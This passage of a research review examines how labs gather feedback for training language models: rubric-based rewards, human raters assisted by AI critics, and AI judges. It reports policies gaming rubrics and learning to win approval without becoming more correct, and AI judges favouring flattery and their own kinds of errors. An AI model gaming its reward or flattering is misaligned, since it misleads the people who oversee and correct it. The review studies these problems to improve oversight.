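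The attacks' exact success rates are uncertain. When Qin and colleagues kept one model's rubrics and the same 45 attacks but changed the AI system that checked for unsupported claims, the rate rose from 33% to 76% in one case and to 67% in another. The attacker could also read the rubric, whereas a policy in training normally can't and has to learn by trial and error what earns reward.

On the 45 hardest questions, no attacks succeeded against carefully specified rubrics, while at least 36% succeeded against the rubrics written by each model. But the researchers based the carefully specified rubrics on statements of exactly what the evidence did and did not support, and the checker used the same statements. This shows that a rubric can reward honesty if its author has already worked out what the evidence doesn't support. An expert writing rubrics under a time limit won't always have done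 that.

### Would expert-written rubrics avoid the problem?

Labs can object that Mahmoud and colleagues used machine-written rubrics on a small model and let AI judges decide which answers were better. These are serious limits. Like the crowdworker experiments, the study may describe a cheap version of the pipeline rather than the one labs use. Scale AI also sells expert-written data, so it has a commercial interest in evidence that cheap rubrics fail, although the researchers don't claim that expert rubrics would solve the problem.

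The study's own checks answer only some of the objections. The weak judge's result appeared again with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, but the researchers didn't use these policies to test what rubrics leave out. They ran each configuration once. The stronger models scored about 80 out of 100 for agreement with medical and science experts' verdicts on whether answers met listed criteria. That score is respectable, but it doesn't measure agreement about which answer was better overall.

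Machine-written and human-written rubrics differ. *RubricRAG* (2026) compared the two on HealthBench and a set of research questions. Rubrics that models wrote without examples or special training overlapped little with the human ones in wording and only moderately in meaning. Physicians also seem to pay more attention to what an answer should avoid, since such criteria carry 22.5% of the weight in HealthBench, compared with under 9% in the rubrics used for training. But about three quarters of HealthBench's weight rewards answers for including something.

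As the table above shows, the policy's answers deteriorated less on HealthBench prompts, where they grew to about 3,400 characters, compared with 5,800 on the other prompts. This is not evidence that training on physicians' rubrics is safer, because the policy was trained on machine-written rubrics and the judges who rated the separate qualities saw no rubric.

Testing this would require training the same policy once on each kind of rubric and asking physicians to compare the results without seeing either rubric. No published study appears to have done this. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small training run on 402 prompts with expert-curated criteria, in which the average score on held-out prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795. But the score came from the same kind of rubric, so it couldn't measure flaws the criteria didn't cover. The researchers also used the held-out prompts to pick the best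 of ten checkpoints.

Expert rubrics will probably have some omissions too, because their authors have to predict a model's mistakes. They will probably also favour coverage, because useful content is easier to list than possible errors. The result from a 7-billion-parameter model doesn't show how often expert rubrics would let a serious mistake through. A physician who knows that patients often take too much paracetamol would add the missing criterion in a few seconds.

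### Repairing the rubric or the training

Several teams have tried to make rubrics harder to exploit. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ignored a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. They scored all answers to the same prompt with the same reduced rubric, so the scores remained comparable. The idea is that a trick that satisfies one criterion no longer earns credit every time, whereas a generally better answer scores well on almost any selection of criteria.

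The researchers, also from Scale AI, trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and tested them with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without dropout, the largest model's score on the hard part of HealthBench peaked at 31.2% and averaged 28.2% late in training. Dropping half the criteria raised the late average to 30.1%. In science, the late average rose from 50.4% to 57.4%. Dropping groups of similar criteria together helped further, because otherwise a near-duplicate of a dropped criterion could keep rewarding the same trick.

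Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. In science, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. The peaks were nearly the same, so a developer who stopped training at the right moment would get most of the benefit without dropout. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way to find that moment without an expensive judge. They compare the probabilities the policy assigns to a set of rubric-guided answers when the rubric is in its input and when it isn't. In their runs, the gap between the two probabilities stopped closing within 100 steps of when the stronger models' scores peaked.

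Neither method can supply a missing criterion. The warfarin rubric omits the dose, and randomly ignoring half of its criteria won't add it. The stronger judge in the dropout experiments also graded with a rubric, so the measured gains mostly come from reducing credit that the weak judge gave by mistake.

Developers can also change the rubric as the policy changes. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe systems that update their criteria using the policy's latest outputs, which could expose mistakes that nobody predicted. They warn that a rubric and a policy that adapt to each other may form a feedback loop in which the criteria drift. The dropout paper tested a more limited change, giving more weight during training to whichever criteria best separated the current answers. The late HealthBench average was 27.0% with this change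 and 28.2% without any intervention, perhaps because the criteria that separate answers best are often the ones the policy is learning to game.

Developers can also look for omissions in a rubric before training starts. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have one model write a bad answer that still satisfies every criterion, and another revise the rubric to catch it. In their example, a rubric for a question about France's capital checks only that the answer says Paris, so an answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks. The revised rubric also checks the location. After up to seven rounds, the rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt and 74.0% for the best competing method. Models trained on the revised rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons.

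*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) refines rubrics by checking which criteria a set of example answers passes, then adding missing criteria and removing shallow ones. The resulting scores matched those from expert-written rubrics 9% more closely than the best alternative did, and training on them gave a 4.5% higher HealthBench score.

These repairs should catch the paracetamol dose, since any capable model can identify 8 grams as too much. They are less likely to catch a false claim that the models would also rate as true. In *Rubric Armor*, an AI judge must confirm that an answer is defective before anyone revises the rubric, so a mistake that the judge misses stays out of the rubric and still doesn't lower the policy's reward.

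## Does AI assistance help raters catch what they miss?

A lab can also keep human raters and show them a model's critique, sources or verdict. A rater might overlook the 8 grams of paracetamol in the warfarin answer, but would probably notice a comment pointing to the dose. How much this helps depends on how often the model is wrong and how the rater responds when it is. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong verdict from the model when the rater could have done better alone.

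### Planting bugs to count what reviewers miss

OpenAI tested AI assistance on its own raters in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024). The assistant, CriticGPT, was a version of GPT-4 trained to write comments on errors in ChatGPT's code. The raters were contractors from the pool that produced ChatGPT's training data. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about fifty minutes reviewing an answer. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline a task. The models are long out of date, but few published studies have used raters this similar to those a lab actually uses.

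Ordinary review can't show how many errors contractors miss, because the lab learns only about the ones they find. OpenAI therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and to describe each one as if they had just found it. The researchers then knew of at least one bug in each altered answer and could check whether another contractor or a model pointed it out.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, and so did ordinary ChatGPT when asked for a critique. (The paper plots the rates but doesn't give them in the text.) After reading the human reviews, McAleese and colleagues thought the main reason was that contractors made fewer comments, followed by gaps in their knowledge, for instance of particular Python libraries, and then by the difficulty of the bugs. The contractors evidently missed many bugs despite their experience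 and fifty minutes per item.

The contractors' performance on these bugs can't be used to estimate how often they miss errors in ordinary training data, because the inserted bugs were, on average, harder to spot and more severe than bugs that raters had previously caught in ChatGPT's answers. CriticGPT also had an advantage because it had trained mostly on inserted bugs. But the contractors who planted the bugs had to check that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts, which made the test harder for the models too.

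The researchers also used a set of natural bugs, but people had already found all of them, so that set can't contain the errors people miss. Using both sets, the researchers found that an earlier form of CriticGPT, before OpenAI added a search for longer critiques, had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. A rater who depended on it would get plenty of help with the common types but none with the rare ones, and would see no sign of the difference on the screen.

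### A second look at "flawless" answers

OpenAI then ran CriticGPT on a large part of the ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless". Most of these answers didn't involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When second contractors rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. McAleese and colleagues report finding hundreds of errors this way.

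This is good evidence that a lab's raters had approved flawed answers in real training data. The 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem, so it isn't the error rate for all the "flawless" answers. Some of the errors may also be imaginary, because nobody checked the contractors' second verdicts against a reference label. A contractor who believed in a bug that didn't exist would count as having found an error. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing problems that the model has invented. But the critic did well on bugs that were certainly real, so most of the errors in the audit were probably real too.

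To study how people and CriticGPT worked together, the researchers pre-filled contractors' review forms with CriticGPT's comments. Contractors often deleted comments and less often added new ones. The resulting reviews were more comprehensive than those contractors wrote alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's reviews, but more than the contractors' unaided reviews. The contractors' main contribution was therefore to remove false alarms, while CriticGPT mainly helped by finding real errors. Other contractors preferred the assisted reviews to the unassisted ones about 60% of the time.

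One experiment in the paper's appendix is closer to the comparisons used in training. Contractors saw two solutions to a programming competition problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and had twenty minutes to say which was correct without running any code. But critiques of both solutions didn't significantly improve their choices. The researchers suspect that the bugs were too difficult for the critic, because they had needed many samples from ChatGPT to get a passing solution. If so, the critic failed on the problems where the contractors most needed help.

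OpenAI didn't train a model on the assisted ratings to see whether they improved it. McAleese and colleagues warn that critic models may remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones. In the 2024 announcement, OpenAI said it was beginning to build similar models into the labelling process for ChatGPT.

Trębacz (2025), in the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, reported that a model reviewed every proposed change to OpenAI's internal code and that over 80% of developers' reactions were positive. That figure measures whether developers liked the reviews. Unlike the tests with inserted bugs, it does not measure errors that neither the model nor the developer noticed. Trębacz also listed over-reliance among the new risks.

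### Sending the uncertain cases to people

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tried a different way of combining people with AI. It used 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged whether each sentence was accurate, and their majority verdict became the reference label. Crowdworkers from Prolific, screened for general competence but not for fact-checking skill, then judged the same sentences. They could search the web and got through about 25 sentences an hour.

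The AI rater was a Gemini model that split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict among the properly formatted results. The AI rater's confidence was the share of those results that gave this verdict. If it was 62% or lower, the researchers used the crowdworkers' verdict instead.

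| Whose verdict counts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Crowdworkers, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI rater | 87.7% |
| AI rater, with unassisted crowdworkers deciding uncertain cases | 89.3% |
| AI rater, with crowdworkers who saw its evidence deciding uncertain cases | 91.3% |

(The paper's appendix gives the crowdworkers' majority accuracy as 84.7%, without explaining the difference.)

Routing worked because the AI rater's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy. On the 280 sentences below the confidence threshold, the AI rater was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unassisted crowdworkers. Those sentences make up about 15% of the total, so a gain of 11 points on them adds about 1.6 points overall. The researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they reported the results, so the gain would probably be slightly smaller on new ones.

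Routing left more than half of the AI rater's mistakes in place. The AI rater was wrong on roughly 236 sentences, and about 111 of them were among the 280 that went to people. It had high confidence on the other 125 or so, which meant no crowdworker's verdict could correct them. Sending all the high-confidence sentences to crowdworkers would still have lowered accuracy, because the AI rater did much better than they did on those sentences as a group.

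The share of errors made with high confidence may rise when models learn from other models' labels. Hakimi and colleagues trained classifiers on TikTok comments labeled either by people or by a GPT model. The classifiers trained on human labels made 2–14% of their errors with confidence above 90%, compared with 11–30% for those trained on GPT labels. A lab that sends only low-confidence cases to people would find a smaller share of the mistakes made by classifiers trained on GPT labels.

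### Evidence or a verdict?

Jain and colleagues also tested which parts of the AI rater's output to show people. They split crowdworkers into ten groups, one unassisted and nine with different forms of help, and compared the groups on the 280 uncertain sentences.

Showing crowdworkers only search results and selected quotations worked best. When the AI rater's verdict was right, crowdworkers with this evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the unassisted group. When its verdict was wrong, they did about as well as the unassisted group (64.0% against 61.5%). The AI rater's search can find useful pages even when its verdict is wrong, and these crowdworkers never saw the verdict.

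Adding the AI rater's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to as much as 86% when the verdict was right, but made people significantly less accurate than the unassisted group when it was wrong. A verdict shown with a confidence score also caused over-reliance. A verdict on its own may have done so too, but the drop in accuracy wasn't large enough to rule out chance. Participants over-relied on the assistant despite several warnings that it could be wrong, so warnings of this kind aren't much protection. In a separate test, participants who saw the reasoning and verdict over-relied on them even though they could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right.

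Showing two opposing AI arguments avoided over-reliance, but it didn't help people when the AI rater was right. The display had about twice as much text as any other form of help, and the researchers suspect people ignored it.

The benefit of evidence had almost disappeared in a later round with the same pool of crowdworkers, whose individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. Routing uncertain cases to these more practised workers gave 90.3% accuracy without help and 90.5% with evidence. Showing them the reasoning, verdict and confidence together lowered individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

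This casts some doubt on the 91.3% in the table. The round that produced it was open to people who had taken part before, whereas the 89.3% came from the first round, so practice may explain some of the difference. Crowdworkers in the later results improved a lot just by doing the task, which is encouraging for labs, although the better ones may also have been more likely to return. But a lab's contractors probably resemble the practised group more than the beginners, so showing them evidence may help little and showing them a verdict may do harm.

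### A stable average can hide lost corrections

Two later studies, both led by Jain, tested similar methods on a wider range of tasks. In the earlier study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) recruited more than 420 people on Prolific to answer questions on subjects from science to detecting deception. Routing raised accuracy by only 0.4 points over GPT-5-mini alone, because the model's confidence was similar whether it was right or wrong. On the questions the model was least certain about, seeing its two most likely answers raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. The gain was 17.4 points where the model was right and 5.3 points where it was wrong. The smaller gain could be chance, but there was no sign that seeing the answers did harm.

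The larger study, from October 2026, did find a loss. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, assembled 3,957 items on which both people and models made mistakes. Some asked whether an AI's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should carry out a dangerous plan, and others asked about facts, culture or users' preferences. The researchers collected 35,613 judgments from 416 Prolific raters, which comes to three for each item under each of three conditions:

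- Some raters worked without assistance.
- Others saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short argument. The order was random, and the model's confidence was hidden.
- Others worked through smaller questions into which Gemini 3 Flash had divided the task. The answers in which the model had high confidence were already filled in, and raters could change them.

Taking the most common answer among the three raters, accuracy was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with the smaller questions. From these averages, one would conclude that assistance hardly mattered. The picture changes when the items are divided according to whether the model, answering by itself, got them right. Here are the results converted to counts per 1,000 items, first without help and then with it:

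| | Candidate answers, compared with Sonnet | Smaller questions, compared with Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Model right, raters right | 498 → 546 | 493 → 565 |
| Model wrong, raters right | 127 → 71 | 132 → 80 |
| Raters right in total | 625 → 617 | 625 → 645 |

With candidate answers, raters gained 48 correct answers where Sonnet was right and lost 56 where it was wrong, so their total fell by only 8. Their accuracy on items Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with candidate answers, and from 36.2% to 21.8% with the smaller questions.

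Whether this is a bad tradeoff depends on how the lab uses the ratings. If it uses only the human ratings, gains in the first row can make up for losses in the second. But if a model has already rated the same items, the lab learns little from people agreeing with the model when the model is right. It needs people mostly to catch the model's errors (the second row), and that figure fell by about 40%. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) therefore recommends reporting people's responses to correct and incorrect AI outputs separately.

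### How far to trust the drop

The comparisons are observational. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate Prolific studies in July and August 2026, with different people in each condition for any given dataset. Their records don't establish that they assigned people at random, so one group might have contained better raters than another. But a weaker group should do worse both where the model was right and where it was wrong, and the assisted raters did better where it was right. That looks much more like people following the assistant.

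Errors in the reference labels are a bigger worry. The researchers accepted datasets with label accuracy of 90% or more, so up to about 400 of the 3,957 labels could be wrong. Mislabeled items will tend to fall among the roughly 1,370 that Sonnet "got wrong", and a rater whom Sonnet persuades of the correct answer on one of them will count as over-relying. Shi and colleagues found one apparent example, in which assisted raters seemed to have deferred to a false accusation that an AI agent had leaked data. When the researchers read the transcript, they saw that the agent had leaked it. Wrong labels could therefore explain part of the drop, but it's impossible to tell how much without checking them.

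The raters' choices between candidate answers suggest that they were following persuasive arguments. When Sonnet's top candidate was wrong and another candidate on the screen was right, only 11% of raters who picked a candidate chose the correct one on the deception items, and only 16% did on the items about which of two replies a user preferred. Both tasks have two possible answers, so guessing at random would have worked better. The raters didn't know which answer the model preferred, but its argument for that answer was presumably more convincing. The crowdworkers in Sharma and colleagues' study faced a similar difficulty with well-argued misconceptions.

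In one of the deception items, an AI assistant had assumed a user was male when answering a question about their risk of eating disorders. When the user asked about this, it replied that it had no information about their gender. All three unassisted raters judged the reply deceptive, which matched the reference label. Sonnet's favoured answer was that the reply was truthful, and two of the three raters who saw its candidate answers agreed, even though they were also shown the opposite reading.

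Some of the new errors arose because assisted raters were more willing to approve plans in general. On detailed plans that would have been unsafe for the robot to carry out, raters' accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidate answers and to 84.9% with the smaller questions, while it rose on safe plans. A policy trained on their ratings would be penalized less often for complying with a dangerous request.

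Both methods raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when the law or medicine calls for treating groups of people differently. People who lack a piece of knowledge can gain a lot from a model that has it. But candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on a set of factual questions. Sonnet wrote those answers without a search tool, so an assistant with one might have avoided much of this loss.

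Routing each item to either the model or the raters didn't recover the lost corrections. If a lab could always tell whether to trust Sonnet or the unassisted raters, it would get 78.0% of the items right, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of help, and the best routing rule for each averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources alone. Raters who had worked through Gemini's smaller questions also reported more confidence, so a rule that compared confidence chose their answers more often.

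### Would a lab's contractors defer less?

The evidence on over-reliance comes mostly from Prolific, so it has the same limits as the earlier studies of rater error. Shi and colleagues paid people $15 for a session of about an hour and asked them about robots, deception and other countries' customs, subjects few of them would have been trained in. A programmer who has used a library for years has better grounds for rejecting a wrong comment about it. OpenAI's contractors deleted many of CriticGPT's comments, which suggests that skilled raters don't accept every comment they are shown.

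Deleting a false alarm is easier than noticing an omission, though. A contractor who reads that line 12 contains a bug can check that line, but nothing directs them to a bug in line 40 that the critic missed, and a page of sensible comments may make the review seem complete. Skilled raters also have more to lose by deferring, which may be why the full display hurt Jain's practised crowdworkers overall.

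Other studies show that over-reliance isn't inevitable. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people reviewing requests for rulings against defendants who hadn't responded to a lawsuit. An AI assistant assessed each legal requirement for them. The assisted reviewers caught most of the assistant's mistakes, and its correct advice helped them more than over-reliance hurt them. They still over-relied on it somewhat across the requirements, but in few cases for each. A legal requirement may be easier to judge independently than whether a message is deceptive, because reviewers can check the requirement against the documents. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* similarly found that the best form of help varied by task. On law school admission test questions, a model's explanations led people to accept more correct answers and override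 more wrong ones.

Raters who defer to an assistant can make a lab's checks look better, just as contractors who secretly copy a chatbot can. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 410 crowdworkers labelled subjective material, some with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions made the workers more confident but no faster, and moved their labels towards the model's. When the researchers used the assisted labels to grade the same model, its score on some categories rose by as much as 0.56 on a 0-to-1 scale.

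If assisted raters mostly defer to the assistant, it may matter less whether they are crowdworkers or experts, because both would tend to repeat its errors. In 2024, OpenAI had most of what it needed to test for this deference: skilled contractors, bugs whose location it knew, and a critic that missed some of them. It could have given contractors only the bugs the critic had missed and compared how many they found with and without the critic's comments.

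## Does AI feedback correct human errors or repeat them?

If raters often adopt a model's verdict when they see it, a lab might save money by collecting the verdict straight from the model. Labs use AI feedback in two main ways.

One way to produce AI feedback is to give a model written principles. The model reads a prompt, two answers and a principle, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful answer, and picks an answer. Its picks then train a reward model just as a person's would. Anthropic introduced this method in 2022 and calls its list of principles a constitution. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025), the first reward model of this kind learned harmlessness from AI labels but still learned helpfulness from human ones.

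Another approach is to have a model label most items and people label a selected share. In *RLTHF* (2025), a model labels everything first, and a reward model trained on those labels helps the researchers choose items for people to correct. The paper reports matching the quality of full human annotation with far less human work. This doesn't show that the method corrects human errors, because the human labels were the target.

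There is good reason to expect AI feedback to help, because a model doesn't tire or lose pay by spending longer on a search, and it can apply one written standard to millions of answers. But an AI judge has usually learned from human ratings, so it may have picked up the raters' biases. It may also lack the same knowledge as the policy it is judging, especially if the two had similar training, and a principle that favours the truthful answer doesn't supply that knowledge.

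### Flattery, jargon and vagueness

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested which features sway AI judges by changing one feature of an answer at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote answers to 100 questions to add it, then rewrote the results to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions with each other so that side effects of rewriting would affect both.

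Three people judged each pair, and their majority verdict served as the human baseline. For four of the features, the judges were Prolific crowdworkers, who spent about four minutes on each pair. Three of the authors judged the vagueness pairs because those questions were about language-technology research. The baseline therefore measures what people preferred, and nobody established which answer was better.

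The pairs that tested agreement began with a user's opinion, for example that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. Three AI evaluators (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) preferred the more agreeable answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for the crowdworkers. A lab that replaced these crowdworkers with these evaluators would have rewarded flattery more.

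The crowdworkers' average agreement on these pairs was 74.1%, counting a two-to-one vote as two thirds. Three people flipping coins would average 75%, so the crowdworkers' 50% doesn't mean that they consistently saw through flattery. Either they had no real preference or their preferences differed and cancelled out. They also weren't the users whose opinions the answers endorsed, and those users might have liked the flattery more.

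The evaluators' instructions were only to choose the better response and included no principle against flattery. The result therefore reflects an AI judge's default preferences and may not hold for a judge that follows a constitution. The experiment would be easy to repeat with such a principle in the prompt.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested four reward models. The models preferred agreeable answers about as often as the crowdworkers did, but they chose the answer with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for the crowdworkers. They also chose the vaguer answer about 61% of the time, far more often than the authors did. For both jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs.

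The researchers suggest that reward models amplify small biases in their training data. For jargon, the numbers don't clearly support this. In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons, when only one answer contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time, which is higher than the reward models' 47.5%. A simpler explanation is that jargon often accompanies good answers in ordinary data, and the reward models never learned how much people dislike jargon that adds nothing.

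The biases were fairly easy to reduce once the researchers knew about them. They took training pairs that lacked a feature such as jargon, added it to the losing answer, and kept that answer as the loser. With about 1,000 extra examples per feature, the reward models' preference rate for jargon fell by 25.8 percentage points, and their rate for vagueness fell by 29.8. This is an advantage of AI feedback, since retraining a workforce is much harder. But average scores on RewardBench hardly changed, so a lab that relied on that benchmark wouldn't have noticed the biases or their removal.

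### Do AI judges side with crowdworkers?

Jha tested three open-weight judges on MultiPref, the dataset in which two crowdworkers and two experts judged each comparison. Two of the judges were Qwen models and the third was Google's Gemma 4. Each judged a sample of 2,500 comparisons twice, with the order of the answers swapped.

On the main measure Jha specified in advance, which used all the comparisons, the three judges agreed with the crowdworkers' majority more often than with the experts' by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points, though for two of them the uncertainty interval reached zero. The gap was 3.7 to 6.9 points in comparisons where a judge gave the same verdict in both orders. All three judges leaned toward the crowdworkers, so there is probably a small effect.

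Jha suggests that developers often train such models on crowdworkers' preferences, which could have given the judges similar tastes. This is a guess, because Jha had no information about the judges' training data. Jha first thought that noise was hiding part of the lean, in which case more consistent judges should lean more, but withdrew that explanation because the most consistent judge leaned least. The gap could also depend on how consistently each group of people rated. Siding with the crowdworkers isn't necessarily a mistake, since nobody knows which group was right.

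The same experiment casts doubt on whether AI judges apply a consistent standard. Swapping the order of the answers reversed the verdict on 44.6% of comparisons for one judge and about 24% for the other two. In a separate test on 500 comparisons, Jha changed only the format in which a judge reported its verdict, and the judge gave the same verdict just 47.2% of the time. Nearly all the reversals went from the first answer to the second. Labs can turn an order bias into random error by shuffling the answers, or largely cancel it by judging each pair in both orders. Neither remedy works for a preference for flattery, because the judge favors the flattering answer in either position.

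### What mixed pipelines have achieved

Miranda and colleagues, who created MultiPref, also developed HyPER, a method for deciding which comparisons should go to people and which to a model. It predicts how well a reward model would perform after training on a given mixture of human and AI labels, and selects the mixture with the best prediction. In their tests, the selected mixtures produced better reward models than human or AI labels alone. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) notes that they also tested choosing the best of several answers, but left open whether the benefit carries over to training a policy.

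HyPER can give human labels more weight where they help and AI labels more weight elsewhere, but it needs a test with trustworthy answers to determine where each helps. If the people who wrote those answers made the same mistakes as the raters, HyPER would give the raters' labels more weight where they are wrong.

The largest published example of a mixed pipeline is *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from the company Skywork AI. The researchers gathered 40 million public comparisons and cleaned them in two stages:

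- In the first stage, people checked a small set of comparisons under a strict protocol. AI judges labelled a larger set, guided by similar examples that people had checked. The researchers trained a reward model on the AI labels, tested it on the human ones, and looked for more comparisons like those it got wrong. They repeated this eight times.
- In the second stage, reward models and AI judges filtered the remaining millions of comparisons without further human work.

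A reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on the 26 million comparisons that were kept, averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which was nearly nine times as large. On the hardest setting of a benchmark that tests whether reward models can judge substance despite differences in style, the new model got 86.5% right, while its predecessor, one of the four reward models Bharadwaj and colleagues had tested, got 49.3%. This is good evidence that a mixed pipeline can greatly reduce a systematic error, although none of the reported scores measures flattery separately.

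Liu and colleagues then took comparisons that the pipeline had discarded, swapped the preferred and rejected answers, and added them to the training data. The average rose to 88.6, which suggests that the original labels on these comparisons were wrong more often than right. Most of those labels had probably come from models, because the second stage used public data without original human labels. The pipeline may therefore have corrected more AI mistakes than human ones.

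The researchers also measured what each part contributed in one round of the first stage. Filtering by AI judges alone raised the reward model's average score by 0.1 points, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. A second experiment compared three ways of working for the people:

| What the people had | Gain in average score |
|---|---|
| Only the conversation and the two answers | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and guidelines for judging it | 1.1 |
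| Also search engines, AI assistants and a way to run code | 3.2 |

The first gain could be chance, since the three sets of comparisons differed by up to 0.6 points beforehand. People appear to have contributed little when they judged by reading alone, and much more when they could check. The "human" labels in the last row also involved a good deal of AI, although the protocol prohibited leaving the decision to a model. Liu and colleagues didn't report a test of AI judges with the same tools, so the table doesn't show whether the people were necessary. They also acknowledge that their AI judges may have been too weak, and current models are considerably better.

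### How alike are the models' mistakes?

Adding judges from other companies may not remove one model's biases, because models often make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, although each question had three wrong answers. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because one wrong answer is often more tempting than the others, and some of the shared "errors" may be mistakes in the answer key.

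An AI judge used for feedback will approve a wrong answer that it would have given itself. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as right, compared with 67% of a large Llama model's. But the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, getting 51% right while the small Qwen model got 41%.

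Goel and colleagues also found more encouraging evidence when they trained larger models on labels from smaller ones. Averaged over 180 training runs, the larger models' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the 79.2% accuracy of the small models that supplied the labels. The large models trained on these labels correctly answered 71.9% of the test questions that the small model got wrong but a large model trained on correct answers got right. So a model doesn't always learn its labeller's mistakes, which supports the optimist's argument that a network can generalise from the good labels. The gains were greater where the two models' mistakes differed more.

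Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much a panel of AI judges adds. Nine models from seven companies decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. If $k$ judges have errors with an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the panel is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. The correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 2.2 votes, and even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6. On a set of preference comparisons, the nine were worth 2.0. The judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong.

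Kohli also estimated that panels of people are about twice as independent as panels of AI judges. We can't tell from this comparison whether people share fewer systematic errors, because the reference label was the majority view of 100 people. If most of them made the same mistake, it would count as the right answer, and an AI judge that avoided it would be marked wrong.

The problem seems to persist in newer models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared a cheap judge that returns only probabilities with three language models, including GPT-5.6 Luna. On the cheap judge's most confident errors, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated its answer, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were independent. The judges also tended to score more strictly than the human raters, so part of the overlap may come from the judges interpreting the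 scale differently than the humans did.

### When the judge and the policy share a blind spot

Shared errors become more serious when a policy trains against the judge. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained small models on their own verdicts about their answers to school mathematics problems. The models had to answer without working through the problems, which kept their accuracy near 20%. During training, the share of answers the judge approved rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed about the same. Judges from other companies also approved more of the wrong answers after training, so adding them to the panel didn't solve the problem.

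The judge could solve most of these problems. When Zhou made it write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, it approved only about 1% of wrong answers. When Zhou only told it to recompute the answer, it still approved 72%.

This remedy needs a judge that can solve the problem and an answer that is easy to compare, so it's harder to apply to medical advice or a business plan. The failure was much smaller when the policy could reason before answering, and it didn't occur on a set of factual questions that the policy mostly got right. The danger is greatest on tasks that the policy usually fails, which labs have good reason to train on.

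### When does a second source help?

Suppose that people choose the wrong answer in 200 of 1,000 comparisons and an AI judge does so in 100. How much a lab can gain by combining them depends on how many mistakes they share:

| | Independent mistakes | Mostly shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 20 | 90 |
| Only the people wrong | 180 | 110 |
| Only the judge wrong | 80 | 10 |
| Errors left if the lab settles every disagreement correctly | 20 | 90 |
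| Errors left if the lab settles disagreements by coin flip | 150 | 150 |

If the two sources make mostly the same mistakes, the lab can remove only 10 of the judge's 100 errors, even if it always trusts the right source. If their mistakes are independent, always trusting the right source removes 80, but choosing by coin flip leaves more errors than using the judge alone. So the lab needs two sources that make different mistakes and some way to tell which to trust.

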